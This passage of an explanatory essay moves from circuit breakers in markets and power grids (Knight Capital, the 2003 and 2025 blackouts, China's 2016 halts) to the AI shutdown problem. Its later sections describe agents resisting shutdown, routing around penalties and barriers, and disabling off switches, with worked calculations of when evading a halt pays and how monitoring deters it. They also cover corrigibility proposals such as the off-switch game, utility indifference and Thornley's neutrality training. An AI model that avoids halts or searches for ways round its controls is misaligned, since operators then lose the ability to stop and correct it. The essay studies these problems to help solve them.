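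Staff then tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made Power Peg run on those servers too, and the losses grew. Disconnecting the router first would have stopped the trading without anyone needing to know what was wrong. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

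Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control such risks. A firm can comply with that kind of rule by installing a fairly crude breaker. For Knight, a check comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it would have been enough.

### When the breaker spreads the failure

Knight's limit did nothing, but circuit breakers in power grids have done worse by spreading outages themselves. The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' joint task force published its final report on the causes in 2004.

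Grid operators protect power lines with relays, devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault. Some relays detect short circuits by measuring high current and low voltage. That afternoon, several lines in Ohio had failed after sagging into trees that the lines' operator hadn't trimmed, and the remaining lines carried the extra power. At about 4:06 p.m., a relay on one heavily loaded line, Sammis–Star, detected high current and low voltage. There was no short circuit, but the overload produced similar readings, so the relay disconnected the line. Its power moved to other lines and overloaded them too. Within about seven minutes, the cascade had spread through much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

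The task force concluded that relays reacting to overloads in this way had sped up the blackout's geographic spread. Each relay protected its own line, but each disconnection was also part of the cascade. A breaker like this can raise a loop's gain instead of lowering it. The trading firms that stopped buying in the flash crash had the same effect on share prices.

Disconnections also helped to end the 2003 blackout. As lines opened, parts of the grid separated into islands. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces split from New York and kept their power because they were generating roughly as much as they used. The location of the cuts matters because cutting one overloaded line inside a region shifts its load to neighbouring lines, whereas cutting all the lines around a region that can supply itself keeps the cascade out.

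### When the breaker measures the wrong thing

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Automatic load shedding had activated in both countries but did not prevent the blackout.

Load shedding remedies a shortage of power. When consumers draw more power than power stations produce, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Disconnecting some consumers restores the balance. The trouble in Spain, however, began with voltage that was too high. The slides for the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describe the loop. Generators were helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When the voltage rose too far, protective devices disconnected some of these generators. With less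 reactive power being absorbed, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

In the 20 seconds from 12:32:57 p.m., Spain lost 355, then 727, then 928 megawatts of generation. By 12:33:19 so much was gone that the frequency was falling as well, which triggered load shedding, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the blackout explains. So the breaker tripped on a late consequence of the failure and did nothing to bring the voltage down. It may even have pushed the voltage up, because disconnecting consumers reduces the power that transmission lines carry, and ENTSO-E notes that voltage rises when lines carry less power.

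Load shedding probably did broadly what its designers intended, but they had designed it for a different emergency. ENTSO-E confirms that it was active in both countries and blames its failure on the overvoltage, not on a malfunction. ENTSO-E's recommendations also suggest a design problem, since they include updating these defence plans to deal with fast changes in voltage. A partial malfunction remains possible, because the slides don't compare how much load was disconnected with how much should have been.

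The generators' own protection had the same defect as the relays of 2003. Spain allowed its high-voltage grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts (Portugal's limit was 420), so normal voltages could come close to the level at which generators disconnected. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings broke the applicable requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs.

As in 2003, separating parts of the grid limited the damage. The power lines to France and Morocco disconnected within seconds, and T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* credits protective devices with keeping the disturbance from spreading deeper into Europe. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports a brief disruption in south-west France and little effect on the rest of the continent.

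Spain did have shunt reactors, large coils that act directly on voltage by absorbing reactive power. They had helped to steady the grid until 12:32, when about 58% of their capacity was connected and the rest was available. But operators had to switch the reactors on by hand, and the cascade was over in less than a minute and a half.

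## What happens when people inside the loop see the halt coming?

Investors can read the rules of a trading halt and act before it starts, whereas an overloaded power line carries the same current whether or not a relay is about to disconnect it. If investors expect to be stuck with their shares, they may sell while they still can. Their sales move the price towards the halt faster, which economists call the magnet effect.

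### Why an expected halt makes people sell

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled the effect mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In a draft of the same title, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) use a version with two investors who disagree about how fast a stock's payout will grow. One judges the growth correctly. The other becomes more optimistic after good news and gloomier after bad news, so he tends to be the more pessimistic of the two when prices have fallen a long way. In the model, the stock market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls by a set percentage.

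While the market is open, the more optimistic investor borrows from the other to buy extra shares. Suppose the price would be 100 if everyone shared the optimist's beliefs and 90 if everyone shared the pessimist's. The actual price is an average of the two, weighted by each investor's wealth, so it is about 98 if the optimist holds 80% of the total.

The optimist can safely borrow only while he can keep trading. When prices fall, he sells some shares to keep his debt in proportion. He can't do this after the market closes, and a large enough fall in value would leave him unable to repay, so he has to clear his debt before then. The pessimist then has nobody to lend to and must hold all his wealth in shares, which he will do only at a price that matches his own beliefs. So the price at the halt is 90, however little of the wealth the pessimist owns.

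The optimist starts selling before the price reaches the threshold, because each fall makes a closure more likely. Bad news then both makes the shares worth less and gives him a stronger reason to cut his debt, so volatility rises near the threshold. The effect is stronger when the pessimist is poorer. If the pessimist owned 60% of the wealth, the price would already be about 94 and the halt would lower it by only another 4.

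Chen and colleagues measure the magnet effect by comparing the chance that the price falls to the threshold within a given time with a breaker and without one. The two chances are almost equal when the price is far from the threshold. The gap widens as the price gets closer, then closes again when the price is almost certain to reach the threshold either way. A regulator who chooses a threshold using data from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trip, and may set the threshold too tight.

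A circuit breaker that lowers a loop's gain after it trips can raise the gain beforehand. If each sale normally leads to an average of 0.8 more, and fear of a halt raises that to 0.9, each original sale leads to 9 further sales in total instead of 4.

### Evidence from the futures market

US market-wide halts are too rare to show much on their own, so Chen and colleagues looked at how trading changed as the market approached the nearest halt threshold. Their test, described in Vereckey's MIT business school article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, used individual trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Closer to the threshold, trading volume was unusually high, returns became more skewed towards losses, and volatility rose at an increasing rate.

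All of this fits the model, but some of it would probably happen without a breaker, because large falls usually come with important news, which brings heavy trading and volatility. The acceleration near the threshold is harder to explain this way, but the market rarely came close to a 7% fall in those years except in March 2020, when much else was happening.

Hui Chen, one of the researchers, told Vereckey that the March 2020 data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold. He thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, argues in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that the same halts relieved pressure on the market. They disagree about whether the halts were useful, but neither view rules out a magnet effect, which can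 speed up a fall without causing disorder.

The 2017 draft found that a breaker left investors worse off, largely because it assumed a market with no imperfections, where a halt mainly prevents useful trades. In the published paper, Chen and colleagues find that a breaker can raise or lower welfare, depending on why people trade. A halt stops investors from sharing risk, for example by selling shares to someone better able to bear a loss, but it can also save investors who speculate on mistaken beliefs from bad trades. A regulator would need to know which kind of trading dominates, and can't learn that from prices alone.

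### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a steep fall in share prices the previous year. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. If the index moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading stopped for the day. After a 5% fall, a further drop of only two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell for the rest of the day. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second also stops trading for only 15 minutes.

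The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule. When trading resumed after the 15-minute pause, volume rose to its highest level of the day, and the index reached the 7% threshold within seven minutes. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell before the full-day halt.

On 7 January it happened again, and faster. News reports give the length of that day's session as either 14 or 29 minutes, because some count only trading time and others count everything from the opening to the final halt. Macauley (2016) gives both figures in *What just happened to China's stock markets?*, and the sequence of events confirms them:

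| Stage on 7 January | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Trading from 9:30 a.m. until the index had fallen 5% | 13 minutes |
| First halt | 15 minutes |
| Trading until the index had fallen 7% | 1 minute |
| Total trading time | 14 minutes |
| Total elapsed time | 29 minutes |

That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the breaker after four trading days. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, said that the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). The commission also acknowledged a magnet effect. After Monday's halts it had said that the breaker calmed investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016).

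The commission had an interest in playing down the role of its own rule, but investors did have other reasons to sell. China's central bank had just weakened the currency, a survey pointed to shrinking manufacturing, and temporary limits on sales by large shareholders were about to expire. Chen Xingyu, an analyst quoted in DW's *China shares trade suspended* (2016), still thought the breaker was the main cause. In his view, investors had panicked after seeing it trip on Monday and feared they wouldn't be able to sell.

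The bad news probably explains much of the first 5% fall, while the breaker better explains the speed of the fall that followed. On 7 January the market fell the last two percentage points about five times as fast as the first five. But sell orders also pile up during a halt and reach the market together when it ends, which could speed up the fall even if nobody fears a second halt. Similarly, on 27 October 1997 the US market reopened after a 30-minute halt and fell to the next threshold in 24 minutes.

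Two days of halts are too few to tell these explanations apart, and studies of the trading data disagree about whether there was a magnet effect. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) finds that the halts added to volatility instead of steadying the market, and that prices took longer to adjust to news. There is less doubt that the thresholds were badly chosen. Hui Chen points out that Chinese share prices normally move more than American ones, so China needed a wider limit than the United States, but its first threshold was tighter.

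### Gates on money-market funds

People can also rush to withdraw their money before withdrawals are halted. Money-market funds lend for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and their investors treat the money almost like cash in a bank. A US rule adopted in 2014 let a fund's board restrict withdrawals if the fund's weekly liquid assets, roughly what it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets. The board could block withdrawals for up to 10 business days (a redemption gate) or charge a fee of up to 2% on them. The rule was meant to give frightened investors time to calm down.

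Funds had to publish this percentage every day, so investors could see how close a fund was to a gate. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, with $4 billion, or 40%, in liquid assets. If investors withdraw $1.5 billion and the manager pays them from the liquid assets, the fund has $2.5 billion of its remaining $8.5 billion in liquid assets, or 29%, which is low enough for the board to close the gate. Each withdrawal paid this way therefore gives the remaining investors another reason to leave. The manager could instead sell $1.5 billion of longer-term debt to pay them, which would raise the liquid share to 47%.

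In March 2020 investors rushed into cash and government debt as COVID-19 spread. Between 11 and 24 March they withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of assets, from publicly offered institutional prime funds, which lend mainly to banks and companies and serve large investors. No fund closed its gate or charged a fee, but the SEC concluded that the possibility of a gate appeared to have encouraged withdrawals as funds' liquid assets fell toward 30% of their total assets. It also found that managers had an incentive to keep these liquid assets, which were meant for emergencies, and sell longer-term debt instead, even though the markets for much of this debt had almost frozen.

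The gate was only one cause. Some investors needed cash, and investors have reason to leave a fund that is running low on liquid assets even if it has no gate. Funds with a lower liquid share were more likely to have large withdrawals, but some funds with plenty of liquid assets had them too. Some direct evidence about motives comes from an investment manager that surveyed its institutional clients and reported that they saw 30% as a line the fund must not cross. Withdrawals slowed after the Federal Reserve announced lending support on 18 March, so nobody knows how far the run would have gone without it.

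In 2023 the SEC removed the gates and cut the link between liquid assets and fees. Some fund companies wanted boards to keep the power to impose a gate at their discretion, without a published threshold. The SEC refused, because investors could still fear a gate and might be even less sure when a board would impose one. It kept a separate rule that lets a failing fund stop withdrawals permanently while it winds up.

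Large investors in prime funds can still have to pay a fee when withdrawals are heavy. The SEC argued that this fee is harder to anticipate than the old one, because yesterday's withdrawals don't reliably predict today's. It also thought a fee would cause less panic than a gate, since people who pay it can still get their money out.

### When a breaker prevents a run

A halt can also discourage people from rushing to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, model a market with an early and a late period. In either period, a shock may leave many investors needing cash at once. Each sale pushes the price down, so investors who sell earlier get a better price. Some therefore sell in the early period, although they don't yet need cash, to get ahead of the others in case a shock comes later. If no shock comes, these early sales were unnecessary.

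Ideally, a breaker would block only these precautionary sales, but a regulator may not be able to tell them from sales by people who need cash now. If it can't, the best threshold depends on which kind of shock is more likely.

| Situation | Best breaker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shock now is likely | Loose | Many sellers really need the cash |
| A later shock is fairly likely | Tight | Many sellers are only trying to get ahead of others |
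| A later shock is possible but unlikely | Not too tight | A tight limit makes needless selling cheap |

The last row is surprising because a tight breaker makes precautionary selling more attractive. An investor who sells early as a precaution risks getting a poor price for no reason, which normally discourages such sales. A tight breaker limits that loss by stopping trading before the price can fall far. Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits what happened in China. They propose a breaker whose threshold changes with the estimated chances of a shock, so that it is tightest when a needless run would do the most harm. Its success would depend on those estimates, and investors would find a changing threshold harder to understand.

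The model shows that a breaker can prevent a run, but not that existing breakers do. A laboratory experiment in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2020) gives the idea some support. Participants traded in a market where they feared a future shortage of cash and received news about whether it was coming. Breakers could leave them better off when the news was reliable, but could make their trading worse when it was poor. This makes sense because a pause is more useful if people learn something during it that gives them a reason not to sell.

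### Traders have goals, but the crash doesn't

Markets fall between a simple runaway loop and a goal-seeking system. An investor who sells ahead of a halt is compensating for it in the sense used earlier. The halt would prevent her from turning her shares into cash, so she gets the cash by selling early. She can do this only because she knows the rule in advance.

Hardly any of the investors who sold in Shanghai wanted the CSI 300 to fall by 7%, and most would have preferred it to rise. So when the regulator suspended the breaker, they had no reason to look for another way to push the index down. They might still sell because of bad news, but they no longer had to rush to sell before a halt.

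Regulators can reduce the magnet effect by redesigning the halt, for example with a wider threshold or a fee in place of a gate. The same changes would do less to stop an AI agent from avoiding shutdown to pursue a goal, because the agent would still have that goal under the new rule.

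## Why would a goal-seeking system treat a halt as an obstacle?

When an operator halts an agent halfway through a task, the task stays unfinished. An agent that chooses actions by their results therefore has the same reason to avoid the halt as it has to go around a locked door, even if it doesn't fear being switched off. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the halt is, what the agent would have to give up to avoid it, and what else its goals include.

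### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI safety, shows how a system might get around one block after another. In its example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin scores higher. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise all the prohibited drugs, and it looks for a new drug that isn't on the list. Once they have penalised every way a machine might drug people, it plans to pay humans to do it.

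The penalties lower the scores of some plans, but the AI still ranks plans by how much happiness they produce. A plan just outside the penalised category often produces happiness in much the same way as a plan inside it.

Arbital gives three preconditions for this pattern. The AI must search for plans by their consequences, it must have too many options for the programmers to check, and the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can confirm that none of the other eight has the same effect. Chess has too many options to check, but a programmer can define checkmate exactly, so a chess program that searches hard for a win doesn't need endless patches.

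A rule against resisting shutdown has the last of these problems. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that what counts as resisting depends partly on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it delays its shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by doing good work.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted the reasoning in the comments on the Arbital entry but thought it counted against the whole approach. A design that maximises something except in a list of bad cases seemed doomed to him for many reasons, so he expected sensible developers to abandon it rather than keep patching it. He thought that developers who can't define what they want should build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

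Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, replied that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced agents will pick the highest-scoring option from a rich set, which Yudkowsky thought they would. Christiano favoured agents that choose the actions an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that these agents would also maximise something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

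Today's AI agents partly support both of them. Developers don't usually write an explicit goal into a language model, which fits Christiano's expectation. But they do train models with rewards for finishing tasks and penalties for bad behaviour. Training favours whatever scores well, so a model can still learn to exploit a loophole in the penalties.

### When avoiding a halt pays

We can calculate an agent's incentive to avoid a halt in a simple case. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to the agent and an unfinished one is worth 0. The probability that an operator will halt the agent before it finishes is h. The agent can try to prevent the halt. Trying subtracts c from the value the agent receives and succeeds with probability s.

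If the agent leaves the halt alone, it finishes with probability 1 − h, so its expected value is 1 − h. If it tries to avoid the halt, it finishes with probability 1 − h + hs and pays c, so its expected value is 1 − h + hs − c. Avoiding the halt therefore pays when

hs > c

With h = 0.2, s = 0.5 and c = 0.05, not interfering with the halt has an expected value of 0.80, and trying to avoid it has an expected value of 0.85. The agent therefore does better by trying, even though the attempt fails half the time and the operator would probably not have halted it anyway.

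| Situation | hs | c | Leave the halt alone | Avoid the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Task takes a tenth of the time, so h = 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Avoidance costs three times as much | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

A short task removes the incentive to avoid a halt, because the agent will probably finish before one comes. Developers could also give the goal a time limit, so that the agent prefers to shut down after a certain period. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists a proposal of this kind. A more valuable goal strengthens the incentive. If the short task were worth 10 instead of 1 and avoidance still used up 0.05, the agent would gain 0.10 from trying, so avoidance would be worthwhile again.

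Supervision can deter an agent from interfering with a halt. In the original example, suppose operators have a 10% chance of noticing the attempt and cancelling the task. The value of trying then falls from 0.85 to 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.76, which is less than the value of leaving the halt alone.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that almost any goal gives an agent some incentive of this kind, because the agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that they consider one goal at a time. An agent may also value human wellbeing or following instructions, and then defying an operator works against something it values, which raises c in the formula. Thorstad adds that an argument about existential risk must show that agents would resist even when carrying on leads to catastrophe, which would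 defeat many of the goals an agent might have.

Some researchers have tried to prove that trained agents will tend to avoid shutdown, whatever their developers intended. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) describes an agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down and collect a single reward or move to a state that it can revisit, collecting a reward on each visit. Suppose all the visits together are worth 10 times as much as one visit. If shutting down is worth 15 and each visit is worth 1, the agent gets more by shutting down (15 versus 10). If we swap the two rewards, it gets more by carrying on (150 versus 1).

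Every set of rewards that favours shutdown has a mirror image that favours carrying on. So if training is equally likely to teach the agent either version, the agent will avoid shutdown at least half the time. The more states it can revisit, the more often it will avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that training has no effect on what agents do in new situations. In his example, a model that has learnt not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, a model that has learnt to honour requests to stop may honour new kinds of stop request. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues. Knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

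These objections seem right. The theorems show that an agent with arbitrary goals would often avoid shutdown, but developers don't choose goals at random. The formula still holds for any agent that cares mainly about finishing its task, and only tests can show how closely real agents resemble such an agent.

### One open route is enough

A leaky barrier works much better against a runaway loop than against a search. If each event in a loop triggers R more on average, a breaker stops the loop by blocking more than 1 − 1/R of events. At R = 2, blocking 99% of sales lowers that average to 0.02, so the few sales that get through cause hardly any more. But an agent looking for a way around a barrier needs only one route that works.

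Suppose an agent has 100 possible routes, and a barrier stops each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that the barrier stops all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one route is open is about 63%.

| Number of routes | At least one open if the barrier stops 99% | At least one open if it stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
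| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

How well a barrier protects depends on both how many leaks it has and how many routes the agent tries. A more capable agent may think of more routes, so a barrier that held against one version of an agent can fail against the next even if the barrier is no weaker.

The calculation assumes the routes are independent, but real routes often aren't. If all 100 passed through a single lock, they would all be open or all closed, and the chance of finding one open would be only 1%. This is why disconnecting a computer from the network can be more effective than blocking websites one by one.

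It also assumes that the agent can try every route without penalty and without anyone noticing. Suppose instead that it tries routes one at a time, and operators notice each failed attempt with probability 0.1 and stop the agent when they do. The agent then has only about a 9% chance of finding an open route before they catch it. Monitoring helps less if the agent can work out which route is open without trying any, and it doesn't help at all if the agent can also get round the operators' final halt.

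Soares and colleagues don't want to rely on barriers, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather design a system that never searches for ways around its controls than let it search and hope that it fails. That is a good reason to work on incentives, but it doesn't justify giving up barriers before anyone has shown that the incentives are gone.

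### The off-switch game

An agent has a reason to accept a halt if the person ordering it knows something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

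Suppose the robot gives its action a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and the human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human prevents a loss of 10 that would otherwise happen 40% of the time. Disabling the off switch would forfeit that gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never gains by bypassing a human who always chooses correctly, and that it strictly prefers to wait whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

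Thorstad uses the same idea against the claim that agents will resist shutdown. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome should take it into account.

Deference can fail if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot believes the action is good with probability p, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better only when e < 1 − p, meaning the human is less likely to err than the robot thinks the action is to be bad.

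| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A robot that is 99% confident therefore bypasses a human who errs 2% of the time. This is right if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a wrongly confident robot would also bypass the human, and that is when people most need the off switch.

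A robot may also have other ways to find out what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already described a harder case, in which the programmers give a system the wrong idea of what it should be uncertain about. Their example is a system that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't yet know what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. Uncertainty makes a system defer only if the system allows that its whole idea of the goal may be wrong.

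Developers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too certain has less reason to accept correction, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done.

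### Paying an agent to be indifferent

Designers could also compensate the agent for being shut down instead of making it uncertain. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, but not if it were indifferent to the explosion.

In the formula for avoiding a halt, suppose the agent receives a value of u when an operator shuts it down. Avoidance then pays when

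hs(1 − u) > c

In the original example, a shutdown reward of 0.5 makes avoidance break even, and a reward of 1 completely removes the incentive. A reward above 1 would give the agent a reason to seek shutdown. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that people press the button.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If the AI escaped human control and reached its own off-button, it would shut itself down. Such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein argues that this danger is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared.

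A fixed reward for shutting down soon becomes too high or too low. If the agent unexpectedly won a lottery, for example, it could achieve more by carrying on, and the old reward would be too low. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version of Armstrong's method that keeps adjusting the reward, so that being shut down is always worth as much to the agent as what it expects to get without a shutdown. They prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't sacrifice any of its ordinary goal to change the chance of the button being pressed.

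The agent still behaves badly in other ways. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, it keeps running only when the coin lands heads. Its expected value without a shutdown is then 10, and the method gives it the same 10 when the arm shuts it down. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

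The compensating reward also removes any reason for an agent to extend its off switch to the systems it builds. In another example, an agent writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but it won't accept even a tiny loss to do so, because the reward makes up for whatever goes wrong in a shutdown.

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility as more than tolerating shutdown. A corrigible agent must also not deceive its programmers, must keep itself and any agents it creates open to correction, and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Indifference doesn't guarantee all of this, and Soares and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody had completely solved even the simpler shutdown problem. They also point out that shutting down is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a construction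 job, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby.

### Learning from interruptions

Systems that learn from rewards can learn to avoid halts without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box earns an average of 0.5, less than sorting does, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors. In other circumstances, a robot could learn to disable its off button for the same reason.

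Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, and ask which learning methods are unaffected by it.

| Method | How it values an action | Effect of repeated interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Its reward plus the value of the best action available next | The robot still learns the best uninterrupted behaviour |
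| Sarsa | Its reward plus the value of the action the robot actually takes next, even a forced one | The robot can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it |
| Modified Sarsa | Its reward plus the value of an action the robot would have chosen itself | The robot still learns the best uninterrupted behaviour |

Whether a robot learns to avoid its operator can depend on one term in its learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn to behave well in any environment with fixed, computable rules.

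The guarantees hold only in the long run, and for Q-learning and Sarsa they require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether all policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, can be made safe in this way. This gap is significant because developers often train language models with such methods. The proofs also cover only one learner at a time, but several learners can affect one another.

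A robot that acts as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. This is a drawback if it is shut down at 2 a.m. every night, because it should put down its load first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### No preference about when to stop

Utility indifference requires an agent to value carrying on and shutting down exactly equally. Thornley instead proposes an agent with no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, even when one of them improves. In his analogy, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

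Thornley's agent has preferences between runs of the same length. If it will run for an hour in any case, it prefers to get more done in that hour. If it can choose between running for an hour and running for a day, it picks at random. Thornley proves that this, together with some other conditions, leads to a rule he calls Neutrality+, under which the agent compares plans by what they achieve at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is.

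Under this rule, the agent in the original example has no incentive to avoid the halt. It earns 0 if the operator halts it and 1 if it finishes, so leaving the halt alone scores 0 + 1 = 1. Avoiding the halt makes finishing more likely, but the rule doesn't count that. Avoidance also lowers the reward by 0.05 in both cases, so it scores −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.90. The agent would therefore leave the halt alone even if the halt were almost certain.

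If avoiding the halt required no sacrifice at all, the two plans would tie under the rule. The rule also applies only when the system's possible lifespans are the same under both plans.

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to specify good goals first. Thornley argues that even an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would allow shutdown if it followed the rule. Critics warn that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free, so it might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

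*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with the main idea of the off-switch game. It models shutdown as a game in which a robot tries to serve a human's preferences, and each act includes an instruction either to shut down or not to.

Developers can train an agent towards Thornley's rule by reducing its reward when it keeps choosing the same length of life. Cullen and colleagues multiply the usual reward by

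λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where i is the number of the current run, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths, and suppose the agent has chosen the long life in all of its first ten runs. In the eleventh, it receives 0.59 times the usual reward for choosing the long life again and 1.69 times for choosing the short one. It can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose at random.

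Thornley and colleagues (2025) first tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. Cullen and colleagues extended the test to neural networks, training them on 976 grids and testing them on 200 others. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. Cullen's team also trained a language model on written versions of the same choice, with five possible answers.

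| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

PPO and A2C are standard training methods. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects in the length of life it chooses. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths. With two lengths, it runs from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75, so the neural networks' choices were still fairly lopsided. The networks' usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than that of agents with ordinary training. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training boards too closely.

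Thorstad thinks neutral models give up a lot of value that the usefulness score doesn't measure. In one of the written tasks, the model can collect a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, or press it and collect a coin worth 4. A perfectly neutral model chooses each option half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary one can always get 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral model would average 51, but its usefulness score would be perfect.

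Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected is closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. They don't use it because it would reward the preference for a longer life that they are trying to remove. This drawback seems acceptable when an operator decides how long an agent runs, but it could be serious when the agent has to judge whether a job deserves more time.

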